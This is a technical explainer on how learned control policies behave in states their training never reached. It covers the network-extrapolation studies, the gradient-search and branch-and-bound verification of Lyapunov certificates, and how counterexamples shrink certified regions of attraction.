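The third network used GELU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Rocha and colleagues found that the network grew on both sides, although a single GELU neuron is flat on one side and rises in a straight line on the other. It did so because 34 of its 64 neurons rose to the right and 30 to the left. The slopes far out were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. In further runs with 4 to 128 neurons, 14 of 15 networks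 grew on both sides. In the remaining one, every neuron rose to the right, so the output levelled off on the left.

Between −6 and 6, the GELU network was the closest of the three to the true curve, so a test just outside the data would not reveal its poor behaviour at x = 200. A practical test of a policy can likewise miss poor behaviour in states far from the training data.

With an action limit, a GELU policy should behave much like a ReLU policy far from the goal, because a growing output eventually reaches the limit. Policies with tanh neurons, which are rescaled sigmoids, settle at a constant action, and the action at the edge of the data does not predict that constant. In the one-dimensional example, a policy that levels off at −2.5 soon after x = 1 recovers every state up to 2.5, while one that levels off at −1.2 recovers states only up to 1.2.

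Some networks drift towards a constant for another reason. Rocha and colleagues discuss work by Kang and colleagues, who found on eight datasets that networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, tend towards one output as the inputs become less familiar. That output is roughly the constant that gives the lowest average error on the training data. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim about unbounded growth to networks without bounded outputs or normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. A policy that fell back on its average training action would often do almost nothing. In the one-dimensional example, the average of −2x over a symmetric interval is zero, and with u = 0 the state grows by 10% at every step.

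### Early tests on an altered game

The shape of the output does not show how often a real policy fails in states that its training missed. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provided an early framework for measuring this. It sorts states by which policies can reach them. On-policy states are those that the trained policy reaches from its start states. Off-policy states are those that it does not reach but another policy could. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from the training start states. The 15-degree lean in *Cart Pole* is in effect unreachable, because no policy acts there during training.

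The distinction depends on the finished policy, so it is useful when the training data are no longer available. It differs from the distinction between visited and unvisited states, since an earlier version of the policy may have visited states that the final one avoids.

Witty and colleagues tested the framework on *Amidar*, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player fills in the line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies. They trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action from the screen image and choose the action with the highest estimate. Every training game began from the same position. They had built their own version of the game, which let them change the board before play started.

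Filling in a single segment in advance cut the trained network's reward to about a tenth, even though it left less of the board to complete. When the researchers filled one to four segments or moved the player to a random tile, the player mostly stood still and often lost without completing a segment. Networks trained directly on the altered boards reached 77% of the normal score with filled segments and 90% with random player positions, so the boards themselves were not too difficult.

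In the normal game, the networks' estimates of future reward had small errors, about equally often positive and negative. In off-policy and unreachable states, the estimates were always too high, and the reward was lowest where the overestimate was largest. A high estimate therefore did not indicate that the network could handle the state.

Networks from earlier in training generalised slightly better than the fully trained one, and some smaller networks also did better. Starting every training game with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the reward on all the altered boards and in positions taken from human games. *Amidar* has five possible moves and its networks work from screen images, so these figures do not carry over to controllers that read joint angles and drive motors.

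*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ran a comparable test on simulated machines, training policies on one distribution of start states and evaluating them on others. Policies trained on more random seeds did better, and larger shifts in the start states made the task harder.

### Policies that take over from one another

Testing a controller from random states is difficult because no controller could recover from some of them. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) avoided this problem in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* by taking states from the successful runs of other policies. They trained ten policies per algorithm on each of four simulated walking machines, 160 in all. The policies in each group of ten differed only in their random seed. They recorded 200 runs of every policy, kept the 100 with the highest returns and picked five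 states from each. Another policy then took over from each of these states. They counted a failure if the simulator ended the run early, usually because the machine had fallen.

Two of the algorithms were PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from stored data and rewards varied actions. The table gives the failure rate, in percent, when a policy continued from its own states and when it took over from another policy trained with the same algorithm.

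| Machine | PPO, own states | PPO, other policies' states | SAC, own states | SAC, other policies' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two legs, full body) | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d (two legs, moves in a plane) | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Individual policies varied widely around these averages. For SAC on the humanoid, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points, so some policies coped with most takeovers and others with few. Lan and colleagues also tested two PPO variants designed to withstand small errors in the observed state. On several of the machines, these failed about as often as the others or more often.

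Posture may be one reason, since videos of the humanoid showed each policy holding the upper body in its own fixed position to keep balance. A policy that took over from another first had to move the body into its own posture without falling. When Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six humanoid policies on a two-dimensional map, the six groups hardly overlapped. Policies trained from different seeds thus differed both in the states they visited and in the actions they took outside those states, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

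SAC trains a network to estimate the future return. For the humanoid, its average estimate was 590 in the policy's own states, 305 in other SAC policies' states from which the takeover succeeded, and 103 in those from which it failed. So the estimates fell in unfamiliar states, unlike the misleading estimates from Witty and colleagues' networks in *Amidar*. One possible reason is that SAC trains two such networks and uses the lower estimate to prevent values that are too high. The estimates had a spread of about 180 among the successes and 136 among the failures, so the two groups overlapped too much for a single threshold to separate them reliably.

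Two studies of network verification use disagreement between seeds as a warning sign. According to *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), independently trained networks are likely to agree on an input only if their shared decision is good. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) recommends training several networks and keeping a subset that agrees closely over the entire input domain. This method would work well in the one-dimensional example, where the four policies agree perfectly up to x = 1 but take actions of −3, −2, −1 and +2 at x = 2.

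Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Razin and colleagues' linear controllers all start from zero weights, so they all do nothing in an unvisited direction, even if the correct response is a strong push. Rocha and colleagues found a similar effect in a test with an oscillating function, where, far from the data, groups of separately trained networks gave wrong answers with high confidence.

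### Tests from 2026

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, tested policies on families of tasks in which the start position, the goal or both move by a fixed amount from one task to the next. In one family, a simulated car must drive around an obstacle to a goal. They trained policies on the first five tasks of a family and tested them on fifteen new ones. For two robot-arm simulations, they trained on four tasks and tested on six.

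PPO and ARS, two standard algorithms, did poorly in all the experiments. Algorithms designed to transfer between tasks did much better when there was no obstacle, but they too did poorly when there was one, and some runs violated the researchers' criteria in more than 90% of their states. That figure overstates how much of the driving went wrong, because every step after a collision counted as a violation. Moving the goal also changes the task, so unfamiliar states don't explain all of the failure.

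Subramanian and colleagues took the criteria from a network they trained on example trajectories. Its output has to fall along each successful run and be negative in unsafe states. Policies with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks, so the measure is useful for ranking algorithms. It does not prove safety, because the researchers checked the conditions only along sampled runs, and the network had seen examples only from the training tasks, so it has to extrapolate too.

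*SafeExplorer* (2026) trained separate recovery policies to stabilise a machine after another policy has brought it into trouble. Each episode started with the machine in a strongly randomised state. The policies for HalfCheetah and for Go1, a four-legged robot, stabilised the machine from these states with high probability. The policy for Ant had more difficulty, which the paper attributes to a reward that penalises the large torques needed for recovery. If that is right, more data from the difficult states would not have solved the problem.

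*SafeExplorer* notes that the designer chose the random starting states, and that the policy in training can bring the machine into others. For example, the random starts always had the machine facing upwards, but in use it could also end up face down. A high success rate from random starts therefore applies only to the kinds of states the designer thought of.

### When policies cope with unvisited states

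Lan and colleagues' results for Ant show that seeds and unfamiliar states do not always cause failure. The same algorithm that failed in 81.6% of humanoid takeovers failed in only 3.5% of Ant takeovers, which Lan and colleagues attribute to Ant's four legs making it harder to tip over. This fits the earlier finding for HalfCheetah, where narrow start states did little harm. Such machines tolerate many different actions, much as the one-dimensional system reaches its largest possible region with any slope of −0.5 or lower. A 3.5% failure rate is still too high for a stability certificate.

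Yang and colleagues report controllers that worked from many states outside the region for which they had a proof. One controlled a pendulum by observing only its angle, with a second network estimating the rest of the state. The motor could produce 1.36 times the largest gravity torque. In simulation, the pendulum reached upright from many start states outside the certified region. Another controller had to keep a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane at a constant height, using distance readings from a laser sensor. It succeeded from most of the states in the box the researchers chose, although the certified region covered only part of that box.

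These results are only weak evidence about states without data. Yang and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. Their method samples states throughout the region of interest and searches it for violations of the Lyapunov conditions, so many states outside the certified region were probably close to the training data.

A designer can also reduce the number of unvisited states by treating some states as equivalent. If the one-dimensional policy has a built-in mirror symmetry, meaning its action at −x is the opposite of its action at x, then data from positive states cover the negative ones exactly. Mustakim and Lehnert study a general form of this idea. In their example, a player looks for a hidden goal on an infinite grid and is told only whether the last step led closer or further away. A policy that ignores position and distinguishes eight directions of movement can be trained near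 the goal and still work from any distance. They prove a bound on performance from new start states that improves as the number of distinct cases shrinks. Their theory assumes a finite set of observations and actions, so it does not directly cover a controller that reads continuous angles and speeds.

Rocha and colleagues explain that a built-in symmetry is exact at any distance from the data, but only for the changes it covers. A mirror-symmetric pendulum policy treats a fall to the left like a fall to the right, but training still has to supply data for high speeds on at least one side. Lan and colleagues list as an open problem how to certify that a policy won't fail from any state where success is possible.

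## How an unvisited state becomes a counterexample

In the earlier one-dimensional system, the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u. Training episodes stay between −1 and 1, and the policy's output rises with slope 4 beyond x = 1. Suppose an engineer wants to certify every state between −1.4 and 1.4 with V(x) = x². The verifier receives the policy, the formula for the next state, V and the region, but not the training data, so it checks x = 1.3, which no episode reached, the same way it checks x = 0.3.

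Long and colleagues require every state in the box to satisfy at least one of two statements. In the simplest form of the condition, which looks one step ahead, the first statement is that V falls and the next state is still in the box. The second is that V is at or above the threshold, so the state lies outside the claimed sublevel set. A counterexample is a state that satisfies neither. Suppose the threshold is 1.96, the value of V at both edges of the region. Then x = 1.3 is a counterexample, because V is 1.69 there, below the threshold, and rises to 1.82 at the next state, 1.35.

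Checking a given state takes one short calculation, but finding a bad state among infinitely many good ones is hard, and verifiers combine two methods to do it.

### Climbing toward the largest violation

Let g(x) be the change in V over one step, so a positive g is a violation. For the slope-4 policy, g is −0.19x² for x between −1 and 1. For x from 1 to 1.4, g is 1.25x² − 1.8x + 0.36, which is zero at x = 1.2, about 0.13 at x = 1.3 and 0.29 at x = 1.4.

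A gradient search starts at a random state, calculates the slope of g there and takes a step uphill. It repeats this many times and moves any state that leaves the region back to the edge. The search keeps the weights fixed, unlike training, which uses gradients to change them. At x = 1.1, where V still falls, the slope of g is 0.95, so with a step size of 0.2 the search moves to 1.29 and then to the edge at 1.4, where the violation is largest.

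A search that starts between −1 and 1 finds no violation, because g rises toward the goal on that interval and the search ends at the goal, where g is zero. A random start falls in this interval about 71% of the time, and ten independent starts all fall there about 3.5% of the time. Practical searches therefore use many restarts.

Li and colleagues include the boundaries of the claimed set in the search objective. Their systems run in continuous time, so they use V's rate of change instead of its change per step. The search maximises the smallest of three numbers: the rate at which V rises, the margin by which V exceeds the threshold of the small excluded set around the goal, and the margin by which V stays below the outer threshold. If the smallest is positive, all three are, so the state lies in the claimed set, outside the excluded part, and violates the decrease condition.

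A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that tests whether verifiers report false proofs. Some of its problems contain counterexamples that are deliberately hard for gradient search to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems is wrong.

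### Splitting the region into pieces

To prove the condition, a verifier bounds g over a whole piece of the region at once. On the piece from 0.95 to 1, the policy's output is between −2 and −1.9, so the next state is at most 1.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.91. Every state in the piece is at least 0.95, so this one calculation shows that V falls at all of the infinitely many states there.

The same arithmetic fails on the piece from 0.5 to 1. It gives an upper bound of 1.0 for the next state, well above 0.5, although V falls everywhere in the piece. The bound is loose because it combines the largest state with the weakest push, which never occur together. Branch-and-bound cuts an undecided piece into smaller ones and bounds each again. In this example, the bound proves that V falls when the upper end of a piece is less than 12/11 of its lower end. Covering 0.1 to 1 takes 27 such pieces, and covering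 0.01 to 0.1 takes another 27. No finite number of pieces reaches zero, which is one more reason to leave out a small region around the goal.

Further splitting the piece from 1.25 to 1.4 cannot prove the condition, because the condition is false there. The verifier evaluates a state inside the piece, say the midpoint 1.325, finds that the next state is about 1.39, and returns 1.325 as a counterexample. The procedure ends when the verifier has proved every piece, found a violation or run out of time.

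Modern verifiers use better bounds than this. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each quantity with linear functions of its inputs instead of two constants. These bounds reflect that the push grows stronger as x grows, so the program needs fewer pieces. Li and colleagues also run a gradient search inside the pieces with the worst bounds, where a violation is most likely. The number of pieces still grows quickly with the number of state quantities. Halving every range once gives 4 pieces for a pendulum with two quantities and 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve.

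These calculations do not use the visitation distribution, which gave each state its weight in training. A region with one millionth of the total weight hardly affects the return, but a single violating state there refutes any certificate that covers the region. Gradient search can even favour such states, because it moves toward large violations and no training data have corrected the policy there. In the one-dimensional example, every search that finds a violation ends at the edge of the region, where no episode went.

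### Why V fails to fall

A counterexample involves the policy, the box and V together, and any of them may be at fault.

The slope-4 policy causes the failure at x = 1.3 by driving the state away from the goal, and changing V would not help. If a trajectory from some state in the claimed region never converges, no V can satisfy Lyapunov's conditions on the whole region, because the theorem would then guarantee convergence. The violation may appear only after the trajectory has left its starting state. Changing the policy may not help either. In this system, even the strongest possible push cannot bring back a state beyond 3, so a certificate that included x = 3.5 would fail with every policy.

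A box can produce counterexamples even if the policy acts perfectly. In the pendulum of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, the box extends to 12 in both angle and velocity, and each step adds 0.05 times the velocity to the angle. From an angle of 11.9 and a velocity of 12, the next angle is 12.5, which is outside the box. No action could prevent the exit, because the torque changes only the velocity during that step. The pendulum may well come back, but the proof cannot depend on that.

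V itself can have the wrong shape, particularly if it is a network trained on the same visited states as the policy. Suppose the policy's output stays at −2 beyond x = 1, which recovers every state below 2, and V equals |x| up to 1 and 2 − |x| beyond it. From x = 1.3, the next state is 1.23, and V rises from 0.7 to 0.77. The verifier therefore returns 1.3 as a counterexample, as it did for the slope-4 policy, even though this trajectory continues to 1.153 and eventually to zero.

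For some stable systems, the obvious choices of V all fail. One example is the system in which Yarbrough and colleagues found violations in ten of V's sixteen pieces. It has two state variables, a and b, which change at rates −a + ab and −b. Every trajectory converges to zero, but a grows for as long as b is above 1. From a = 1 and b = 10, a reaches about 810 before it shrinks, and the squared distance from the goal, an obvious choice of V, rises from 101 to more than 650,000. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial V works for this system over the whole plane, which is why Yarbrough and colleagues use a network instead.

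The same trajectory leaves the checked box, which runs from −10 to 10 in both variables. The conditions require V to be positive and to decrease, but they still allow trajectories to leave the box. By Lyapunov's theorem, a successful check therefore certifies only the sublevel sets that fit inside the box, which may be much smaller than the box.

Swinging up a pendulum causes a similar difficulty. In the task Long and colleagues use, the motor can produce only a fifth of the largest gravity torque, and any V that resembles the distance from upright rises each time the pendulum swings away. They therefore use a weaker decrease condition, which requires a weighted average of V over the next M steps to be smaller than V now, with weights that average at least one. A state is then no longer a counterexample just because V rises for a few steps.

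Simulating the closed loop from the counterexample helps to find the fault:

- If the state never reaches the goal, either the policy is at fault or the machine cannot recover from there at all.
- If it reaches the goal but leaves the box on the way, the box is too small.
- If it reaches the goal without leaving the box, V has the wrong shape.

Short simulations can mislead near the boundary of the region of attraction. Under the slope-4 policy, the distance from 1.2 grows by half at every step. Trajectories that start at 1.199 and 1.201 are still at about 1.14 and 1.26 after ten steps, although the first will converge and the second will not. A simulation also tests only the state it starts from, so even if it converges, the policy may still fail at a neighbouring state.

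### Why random tests miss gaps

Li and colleagues trained cart-pole controllers without the last stage of their method. These controllers passed the test on random trajectories but failed the gradient search and formal verification. The same happened on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The table shows the share of controllers that passed each check, with the full method for comparison.

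| Machine | Training | Random trajectories | Gradient search | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | without last stage | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart-pole | full | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor | without last stage | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor | full | 100% | 100% | no result |

These controllers did not come from ordinary reinforcement learning. The trajectory test measures whether runs converge, while the other two measure whether V falls at every state, so the violations may be due to V alone. The trajectories started at random states, not at the violations that the gradient search found, so they don't show whether the policy also fails there. The perfect scores make a large region where the policy fails unlikely, but a small one could easily remain.

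Li and colleagues found a similar contrast on their hardest system, a quadrotor with twelve state variables. More than a million simulated trajectories from the claimed set converged, but longer gradient searches with more restarts often found states that violated the decrease condition.

Long and colleagues tested policies trained with reinforcement learning. They trained a V for each finished policy, then checked their multi-step condition at random states from the full state space. They found no violations at 10,000 pendulum states for policies from three algorithms (M = 15), or at a million cart-pole states for policies from two algorithms (M = 20). A third cart-pole policy, trained with PPO, failed to stabilise the pole from some start states.

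The strength of such a result depends on the number of samples. If a share p of the states violates the condition, the probability that N independent random samples all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. After N samples without a violation, we can therefore be 95% confident that the violating share is at most about 3/N. This bound is 0.03% for the 10,000 pendulum states and 0.0003% for the million cart-pole states.

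In several dimensions, a region with such a small share of the volume can still be wide. The table shows how wide a cube of violating states can be if it takes up 0.0003% of the volume, which is small enough that a million samples have a 5% chance of missing it.

| State quantities | Example | Width of the cube, as a share of each range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | pendulum | 0.17% |
| 4 | cart-pole | 4.2% |
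| 6 | planar quadrotor | 12% |
| 12 | quadrotor in three dimensions | 35% |

On the cart-pole, 4.2% of the full circle is 15 degrees of pole angle. On the pendulum, the 10,000 samples could have missed a square about 6 degrees wide in angle and 0.28 radians per second in velocity. Long and colleagues' test is still good evidence that these policies stabilise almost every state, including those seldom visited in training, but it is not a certificate, which allows no exceptions.

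More samples help little in high dimensions. A cube that spans 4% of the range in each dimension takes up about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ of a twelve-dimensional region. A 95% chance of hitting it would require about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ samples, or some 5,700 years at a million per second. A gradient search has a better chance because it can start outside the cube and follow the slope into it.

The 3/N bound also assumes that the samples are spread evenly over the region. If they come from ordinary episodes of the trained policy, the bound applies only to the share of visited states that violate the condition. States that episodes never reach go untested, however many samples there are.

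### Finding whole failing regions

A single counterexample does not show how far the problem extends. Marzari and colleagues describe a newer kind of verification that computes the set of all states in a region where the policy chooses an unsafe action. For a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, for example, the method finds all sensor readings for which the policy would drive forward. These programs also split the region, keeping the pieces where every state is unsafe, discarding those where every state is safe, and splitting the mixed ones further.

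Finding the entire unsafe set exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method needed 6,352 seconds for an aircraft collision-avoidance policy. PREMAP, which finds only part of the set, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds without error. ε-ProVe covered about as much in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%. For a cart-pole policy, PREMAP covered 75.5% in 32 seconds, and ε-ProVe covered 76.5% in 2 seconds with an error of 0.27%.

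An engineer can use the result to collect more data in the failing regions, or to estimate their size and how often the machine would enter them, which an ordinary verifier does not do. However, these programs examine only the policy's output for a single decision, not the machine's motion or V. To find all violations of a stability certificate, they would need to treat the policy, the dynamics and V as one combined function.

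Yarbrough and colleagues do something similar for V. Because V is a ReLU network, the box divides into pieces on which V is linear. Their verifier, Hyperlyve, finds all these pieces exactly and checks them in parallel. On each piece, V takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners settles whether V is positive there. The slope of V is constant on each piece, so Hyperlyve only has to bound the machine's motion. It returns a counterexample from every piece that has one, and their pattern shows where V fails.

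Hyperlyve's speed advantage over general-purpose verifiers depends on how many violations are left. Yarbrough and colleagues tested a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a neural controller. Early in the training of V, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 2.6 seconds, while Hyperlyve took about two minutes to find one in each of 545 pieces. Late in training, only one piece still contained a violation. Hyperlyve found a counterexample there in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN needed about 3,160 seconds, and Vibecheck found none within an hour. Random tests are also most likely to miss isolated violations like this one.

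### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's Lyapunov benchmark has 80 problems for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. In each problem, the task is to prove that V decreases throughout the ring where V lies between two set values, and verifiers have less than half a minute per problem on average. The designers made the task easier by replacing the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, and the combined network has only 275 parameters. A proof for this approximation applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

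A second benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, called cersyve, comes closer to the problem of unvisited states because its certificates must hold over the entire bounded state space. They concern safety, which means that a machine never enters a forbidden state, rather than convergence to a goal. Three verifiers settled all twelve problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The counterexamples were easier to find than the proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs a gradient search and then calculates bounds without splitting, found all six counterexamples but none of the proofs.

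Vibecheck came a close second to α,β-CROWN in the overall ranking. Its two developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding can make a state near the boundary look like a counterexample when it isn't, or hide a real one. In 2026 the organisers therefore recalculated the network's output at every reported counterexample. If a state violated the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they gave the verifier full points but did not count the state as evidence against another verifier's proof. In the longer term, they want verifiers to supply proofs that other programs can check.

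Proofs for the machine's actual equations still take a lot of computation. With their extended version of α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues verified a pendulum in about 4 seconds and a cart-pole in about 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, a 58-hour run proved only that no trajectory leaves one particular sublevel set. This weaker claim requires V to fall only in a thin shell around the set, so the verifier could ignore the interior. Long and colleagues list as a limitation that current tools cannot yet formally verify reinforcement-learned policies together with a learned V and learned weights.

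Exact enumeration also has limits. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network against either of the two main Lyapunov conditions is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Hyperlyve enumerated 6.4 million linear pieces of one network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes. It also certified epidemic models with up to ten state quantities, but these have no neural controller. The largest system it certified with a neural controller was the robot arm, which has four state quantities.

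## How counterexamples shrink the certified region

A counterexample refutes the claim that every state below a particular threshold of V converges. Whether the problem is in the policy, the box or V, the engineer can keep all three and lower the threshold until the sublevel set no longer contains the counterexample. The smaller set may pass the verifier, but it often excludes far more states than those where a condition fails.

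### The lowest violating value sets the threshold

A state is violating if V does not decrease from it to the next state, or if the next state lies outside the region of interest. The largest threshold that the engineer can certify with this V is m, the lowest value of V at any violating state outside the small region around the goal that most certificates leave out.

1. Take a start state where V is below m. It is not a violating state, so V falls and the next state is still in the region of interest. V is below m there too, so the same holds at every later step, and Lyapunov's argument shows that the trajectory converges.
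2. Any threshold above m admits at least one violating state, and the proof breaks down there.

Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, apply this rule to controllers that make vehicles follow a path. They write that "a handful of states determines" the threshold.

The rule depends only on the value of V at the violating state, not on that state's direction from the goal. In the earlier one-dimensional system, the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u and the policy learned u = −2x between −1 and 1. Suppose that its output rises with slope 4 above 1, as before, but keeps the slope of −2 below −1. Every state between −3 and 1.2 then converges to the goal. With V(x) = x², the lowest violating value is 1.44, at x = 1.2, so the certified region runs only from −1.2 to 1.2. The violation at 1.2 leaves the states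 between −3 and −1.2 uncertified, even though they converge and V falls at every one of them. A V that grew 6.25 times more slowly to the left of the goal would certify the whole interval from −3 to 1.2.

### Why the loss grows with dimension

When V is a quadratic function, its sublevel sets are ellipses or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Dividing the threshold by four halves the width of the set in every direction. In n dimensions this divides the volume by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for a pendulum with two state variables and 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve. When there are many state variables, even a modest cut in the threshold removes much of the volume, as the last column shows.

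| State quantities | Example | Volume left if the radius halves | Volume left if the radius shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pendulum | 1/4 | 81% |
| 4 | cart-pole | 1/16 | 66% |
| 6 | planar quadrotor | 1/64 | 53% |
| 12 | quadrotor in three dimensions | 1/4,096 | 28% |

The same arithmetic helps in reading published comparisons. For a planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report an average region volume of about 6.6 million for their method and 44.5 for the best earlier one, a ratio of roughly 150,000. Spread evenly over six dimensions, this is a factor of about 7.3 in each. That factor is still large, but it gives a better idea of how much farther the quadrotor can tilt or drift and still recover. These regions passed a gradient search but have no formal proof.

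### A gap that covers 2.5% of a box

A two-dimensional example shows how much of a region can't be certified because of the policy, and how much more is lost because of the certificate. The state is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the region of interest is the square where both are between −2 and 2, which has an area of 16. Almost everywhere in this square, the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, so the state moves straight towards the goal at (0, 0).

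The exception is a strip where x₁ is between −0.2 and 0.2 and x₂ is between 1 and 2. The policy never visited this strip in training, and there it increases x₂ by 10% at every step until the state leaves the square. Suppose the policy does the same above the square, so the state never returns. The strip has an area of 0.4, which is 2.5% of the square.

Some states outside the strip also fail, because their straight path to the goal enters it. All failing states lie in the wedge where x₂ ≥ 1 and |x₁| ≤ x₂/5. The wedge has an area of 0.6, or 3.75% of the square, so more than 96% of the square converges. Some steps jump past a corner of the strip, so the exact failing area is slightly smaller, at 0.57, and the converging area is 15.43.

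Without the strip, the method of Yang and colleagues certifies the entire square using V = x₁² + x₂². With the strip, the lowest value of V at any violating state is 1, at the point (0, 1), so the certified region is the circle of radius 1, with an area of 3.14. The strip covers 2.5% of the square but reduces the certified area by 80%.

The gap's position affects the certified area far more than its size does. A strip a tenth as wide would still contain the point (0, 1), so the certified area would stay at 3.14. If the strip began at x₂ = 1.8 instead of 1, the threshold would be 3.24 and the certified area 10.18.

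Changing V alone recovers much of the loss. With V = x₁²/4 + x₂², the lowest violating value is again 1, but the sublevel set is an ellipse that reaches from −2 to 2 in x₁ and from −1 to 1 in x₂. Its area is 6.28, twice that of the circle. A V with a notch at the strip does much better still:

V(x) = max(|x₁|/2, |x₂|/2, 5x₂ − 20|x₁|)

When the state shrinks by 10%, so do all three terms, so V falls everywhere outside the strip. Inside the strip, the third term is at least 5 − 4 = 1, so a threshold of 1 excludes the whole strip. The certified region is the square minus a triangle with its tip at (0, 0.2) and a base of width 0.9 on the upper edge. The triangle has an area of 0.81, which leaves 15.19 of the square's 16.

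| V | Certified area | Share of the square | Converging area left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | 3.14 | 20% | 12.29 |
| x₁²/4 + x₂² | 6.28 | 39% | 9.15 |
| with a notch | 15.19 | 95% | 0.24 |

All three rows use the same policy. It causes the failures in 0.57 of the square, and no choice of V can certify that part. The last column is the certificate's loss, which a better V can reduce without changing the controller. The engineer can also retrain the policy in the strip, and the plain circular V would then certify all 16.

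With more dimensions, the same kind of gap is easier to miss and shrinks the certified region more. In a box from −2 to 2 in each of six state variables, a strip where x₂ is between 1 and 2 and the other five are between −0.2 and 0.2 fills only 0.00025% of the volume. With the squared distance as V, the certified region has a volume of 5.2, compared with 4,096 for the whole box. Much of this difference comes from geometry, because even the largest ball that fits in the box fills only 8% of it. The strip then halves the ball's radius, which divides its volume by 64.

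### How much a better V can recover

In principle, a well-chosen V can remove almost all of the certificate's loss. *Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization* (2017) describes a classical result for stable systems that move smoothly in continuous time: some Lyapunov function has sublevel sets inside the region of attraction that match it to any desired accuracy. The result does not provide a way to find this function or guarantee that a verifier could check it in reasonable time. The notched V above was easy to write down only because the strip's position and the trajectories' straight paths were known in advance.

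Malik and colleagues estimated the true region by simulating 50,000 start states, then calculated how much of it each learned V covers. Their controllers follow explicit formulas instead of coming from reinforcement learning, and only V is a neural network. In the first two cases, a unicycle (a simple wheeled vehicle) follows a circle or a wave-shaped path. In the third, a planar quadrotor flies around a vertical circle.

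| V | Unicycle, circle | Unicycle, wave | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 8.3% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Learned | 72.0% | 83.4% | 19.1% |
| Exact function, same threshold as the learned one | 85.4% | 88.1% | 46.8% |

The exact function in the last row is the one the network is trained to approximate, and it approaches 1 at the edge of the true region. On the quadrotor, counterexamples lowered the threshold for the learned V to between 0.12 and 0.25. At that threshold, even the exact function covers less than half of the true region, and errors in the learned shape reduce coverage by another 28 percentage points. The exact function has no counterexamples inside the region, so the low threshold also results from errors in the learned V. The controller causes none of the shortfall in this table, because coverage is measured against the region it actually stabilises.

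The thresholds in this study come from random samples, including a final test on a million states, so the estimated regions may be slightly too large. When Malik and colleagues separately simulated a million states for each case, they found one state that was inside an estimated region but failed to converge safely.

Training can also favour V functions with larger sublevel sets. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) builds V so that it rises along every straight line away from the goal, which means its sublevel sets have no holes or separate islands. Training finds the largest square that fits inside the current sublevel set and adjusts the network to enlarge that square. On systems with two to four state variables, this gave larger regions in about half the training time of the method it builds on.

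### Where V has to fall

The threshold rule uses violating states only to limit the sublevel set. Yang and colleagues explain that earlier methods for neural controllers were stricter. Those methods first had to prove that V falls at every state in the box, and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box. A single violating state makes the first step fail, even if V is so high there that the state could never belong to the certified region.

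In the two-dimensional example, the older method certifies nothing on the square from −2 to 2, because V rises in the strip. The engineer has to shrink the square until it lies just inside −1 to 1. The circular V then certifies the same area as before, 3.14. For the elliptical V, the largest sublevel set that fits in the smaller square has an area of 1.57, a quarter of what the threshold rule certifies with the same V.

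Yang and colleagues replaced the two steps with the either-or condition from the previous section. In their version, with a chosen threshold ρ, every state x in the box has to satisfy at least one of these statements:

- V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), and the next state f(x, π(x)) is in the box;
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

The constant κ lies between zero and one and sets a minimum speed of convergence. At κ = 0.1, V at least halves every seven steps. The second statement exempts states outside the claimed set, so the verifier doesn't have to prove anything about the policy's behavior there.

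The certified region is the part of the box where V is below ρ. States there do not satisfy the second statement, so they must satisfy the first, and the argument for the threshold rule applies.

Because the sublevel set no longer has to fit in the box, the new method certified a whole square in the background section, where the older one certified only the inscribed circle.

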